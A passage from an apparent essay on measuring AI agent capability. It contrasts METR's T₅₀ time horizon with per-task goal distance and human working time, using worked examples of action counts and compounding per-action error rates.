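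T₅₀ also differs from the goal distance d, because T₅₀ describes an agent's performance over a set of tasks, while d is a property of a single task and is the same for every agent. The closest counterpart to d is the human time t for one task, but the two can differ greatly.

Two tasks that each take a person an hour have the same length on METR's scale, but they can need very different numbers of actions. In one, the person fills in 60 forms, one a minute, and each form needs 13 actions, for a total of 780. In the other, they change a line in a configuration file, start a test that runs for 55 minutes and read the result, which takes perhaps five actions. An agent that gets each action right 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete the first task 46% of the time and the second 99.5% of the time.

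Changing the unit of action can reverse which task is longer. If the agent may write a script, it can fill in all 60 forms with one tool call, and the longer task becomes the shorter one. The human time is still an hour, because it was measured with a person using a keyboard and mouse.

A person may spend 59 minutes looking for the cause of a fault and one minute correcting it. Once the cause is known, the goal distance is only a few keystrokes. The working time t therefore includes the time spent finding missing information, just as a newcomer's action count in ARC-AGI-3 includes the actions spent finding it. Working time also includes reasoning, which the action count leaves out.
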